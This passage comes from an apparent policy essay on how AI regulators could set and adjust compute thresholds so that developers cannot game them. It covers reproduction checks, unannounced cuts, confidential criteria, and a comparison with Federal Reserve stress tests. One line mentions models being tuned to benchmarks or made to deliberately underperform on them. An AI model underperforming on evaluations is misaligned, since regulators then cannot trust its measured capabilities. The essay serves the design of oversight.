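This makes gaming harder for a developer that wants a high threshold, because it has to influence both estimates. Even if it lobbies successfully for a convenient statistical method, an independent team could still find a training recipe that needs little compute. If the developer keeps such a recipe secret but uses it, a regulator with the new models' test scores and compute records can still detect its effect. A developer could escape both checks by leaving a secret method unused, but its models would be worse.

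Using the lower figure makes it easier to push the threshold down. A market leader that wanted to burden smaller rivals could give the team a recipe tuned narrowly to the tests. Before accepting a large saving in compute, the regulator would need results from a second set of tests that the team had not seen.

At the January 2026 nanochat run's cost per operation, a run of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $11 million, plus the cost of failed attempts. A national regulator could afford that every three years.

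Developers would find the check harder to plan around than an ordinary index. In the example, it would roughly halve the threshold on top of that year's normal cut. The regulator could publish the result and then spread the extra cut over twelve months, so that no developer faced a sudden change in the middle of a training run. The threshold would stay too high a little longer, but this would add little to the three years the error had already gone undetected. Annual checks would lead to smaller corrections, but the regulator would have to pay for three times as many reproductions.

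### Unannounced cuts

If developers don't know when a cut will come, they can't plan to finish a run just before it. Suppose the threshold will fall threefold on one day in the year, every day is equally likely, and algorithmic progress is threefold a year. Finishing a run a month earlier lowers the chance that the cut comes first by 1/12. On a logarithmic scale, this raises the threshold that applies to the run by an average of ln(3)/12, but using algorithms that are a month older loses the same amount, so on average the developer gains nothing by finishing earlier.

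Small monthly cuts on known dates are a better remedy for rushing than a cut on a random date. Both remove nearly all of the gain, but a random date creates uncertainty for honest developers. A developer that finishes in June wouldn't know whether it may use 10^26 FLOP or only a third of that, so it would have to design a smaller model or risk being covered. The random date also stops working late in the year, because if the cut hasn't happened by 1 December, everyone knows it must happen that month.

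### Confidential criteria

A regulator could also publish the threshold but keep secret how it calculates the next one. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) makes the economic case for this. It considers a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier and an employer who doesn't. If the worker knows how the employer rewards each task, he puts too much effort into the easy one. If he doesn't know which task will earn more, he is safer working on both. Secrecy reduces gaming but exposes the worker to more risk, and the paper identifies conditions in which the employer still does better with it.

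By the same reasoning, a developer that doesn't know which benchmarks will count can't easily tune its models for them or deliberately underperform on them. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of research on rules that people try to game, describes a related result, that an organisation that sorts people by a rule may need to make the rule partly random to be as accurate as possible. The survey adds that random rules can be legally problematic. A company whose threshold depended partly on chance would have obvious grounds to challenge it in court.

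Secrecy also encourages people to work out the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) gives the example of credit scores, where lenders keep the formula secret and the internet is full of advice on raising a score. A large AI developer could do the same with an index, comparing each year's result with its own data to find the method that fits best. Small developers would have less data and fewer statisticians, so secrecy could give the largest firms an advantage.

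A regulator with a confidential formula could also hide a mistake or favour a company, and outsiders would struggle to tell. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that people should not simply accept an organisation's claim that it must keep a decision system secret to prevent gaming, because the secrecy can also protect the organisation from accountability. The article is about those who develop and use automated decision systems, but the point applies to regulators too. AI Futures Project similarly argues that corruption is easier to catch under a compute limit than under expert judgements of risk, because a company has either exceeded the limit or not.

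American bank regulation shows how hard it can be to keep criteria confidential. The Federal Reserve tests every year whether large banks could survive a severe recession, and since 2020 the results have helped set how much capital each bank must hold. It published some information about its models, but not enough for banks to reproduce the results. Volkova's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, criticised the limited transparency, the large changes from year to year and the lack of a meaningful appeal. One concern about fuller disclosure was that banks that understood the models could game the result to lower their capital requirements.

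Several business groups sued, claiming that the secrecy broke the law on how federal agencies make rules, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. The Federal Reserve then proposed publishing full documentation every year and inviting comments on major changes. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argued that this would help banks understand how much capital each line of business needs and plan further ahead. AI developers could make much the same argument about training runs.

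The board voted six to one in September 2026 to adopt the changes, along with a plan to average each bank's results over two years, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). The Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly variation in capital requirements without much effect on their overall level, according to Bao's *Federal Reserve passes stress test reform by six votes to one* (2026, in Chinese). Michael Barr, who voted against them, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient.

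It is too early to tell whether Barr is right. But the case shows that regulated firms will fight a secret formula when it determines something expensive, and that a regulator may give way. Banks had been subject to these tests for more than a decade. A new AI regulator would have less experience and probably less authority, so it shouldn't choose a design that depends on keeping its method secret for the long term.

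The regulator could keep the test questions behind the index secret to limit narrow tuning. This would burden developers much less than hiding the threshold or the date of the next cut, because a company needs both to plan a run but can count FLOP without seeing the questions. To let outsiders check the work, the regulator could publish the method in advance, replace some of the questions after each review and release the old ones with every model's scores.
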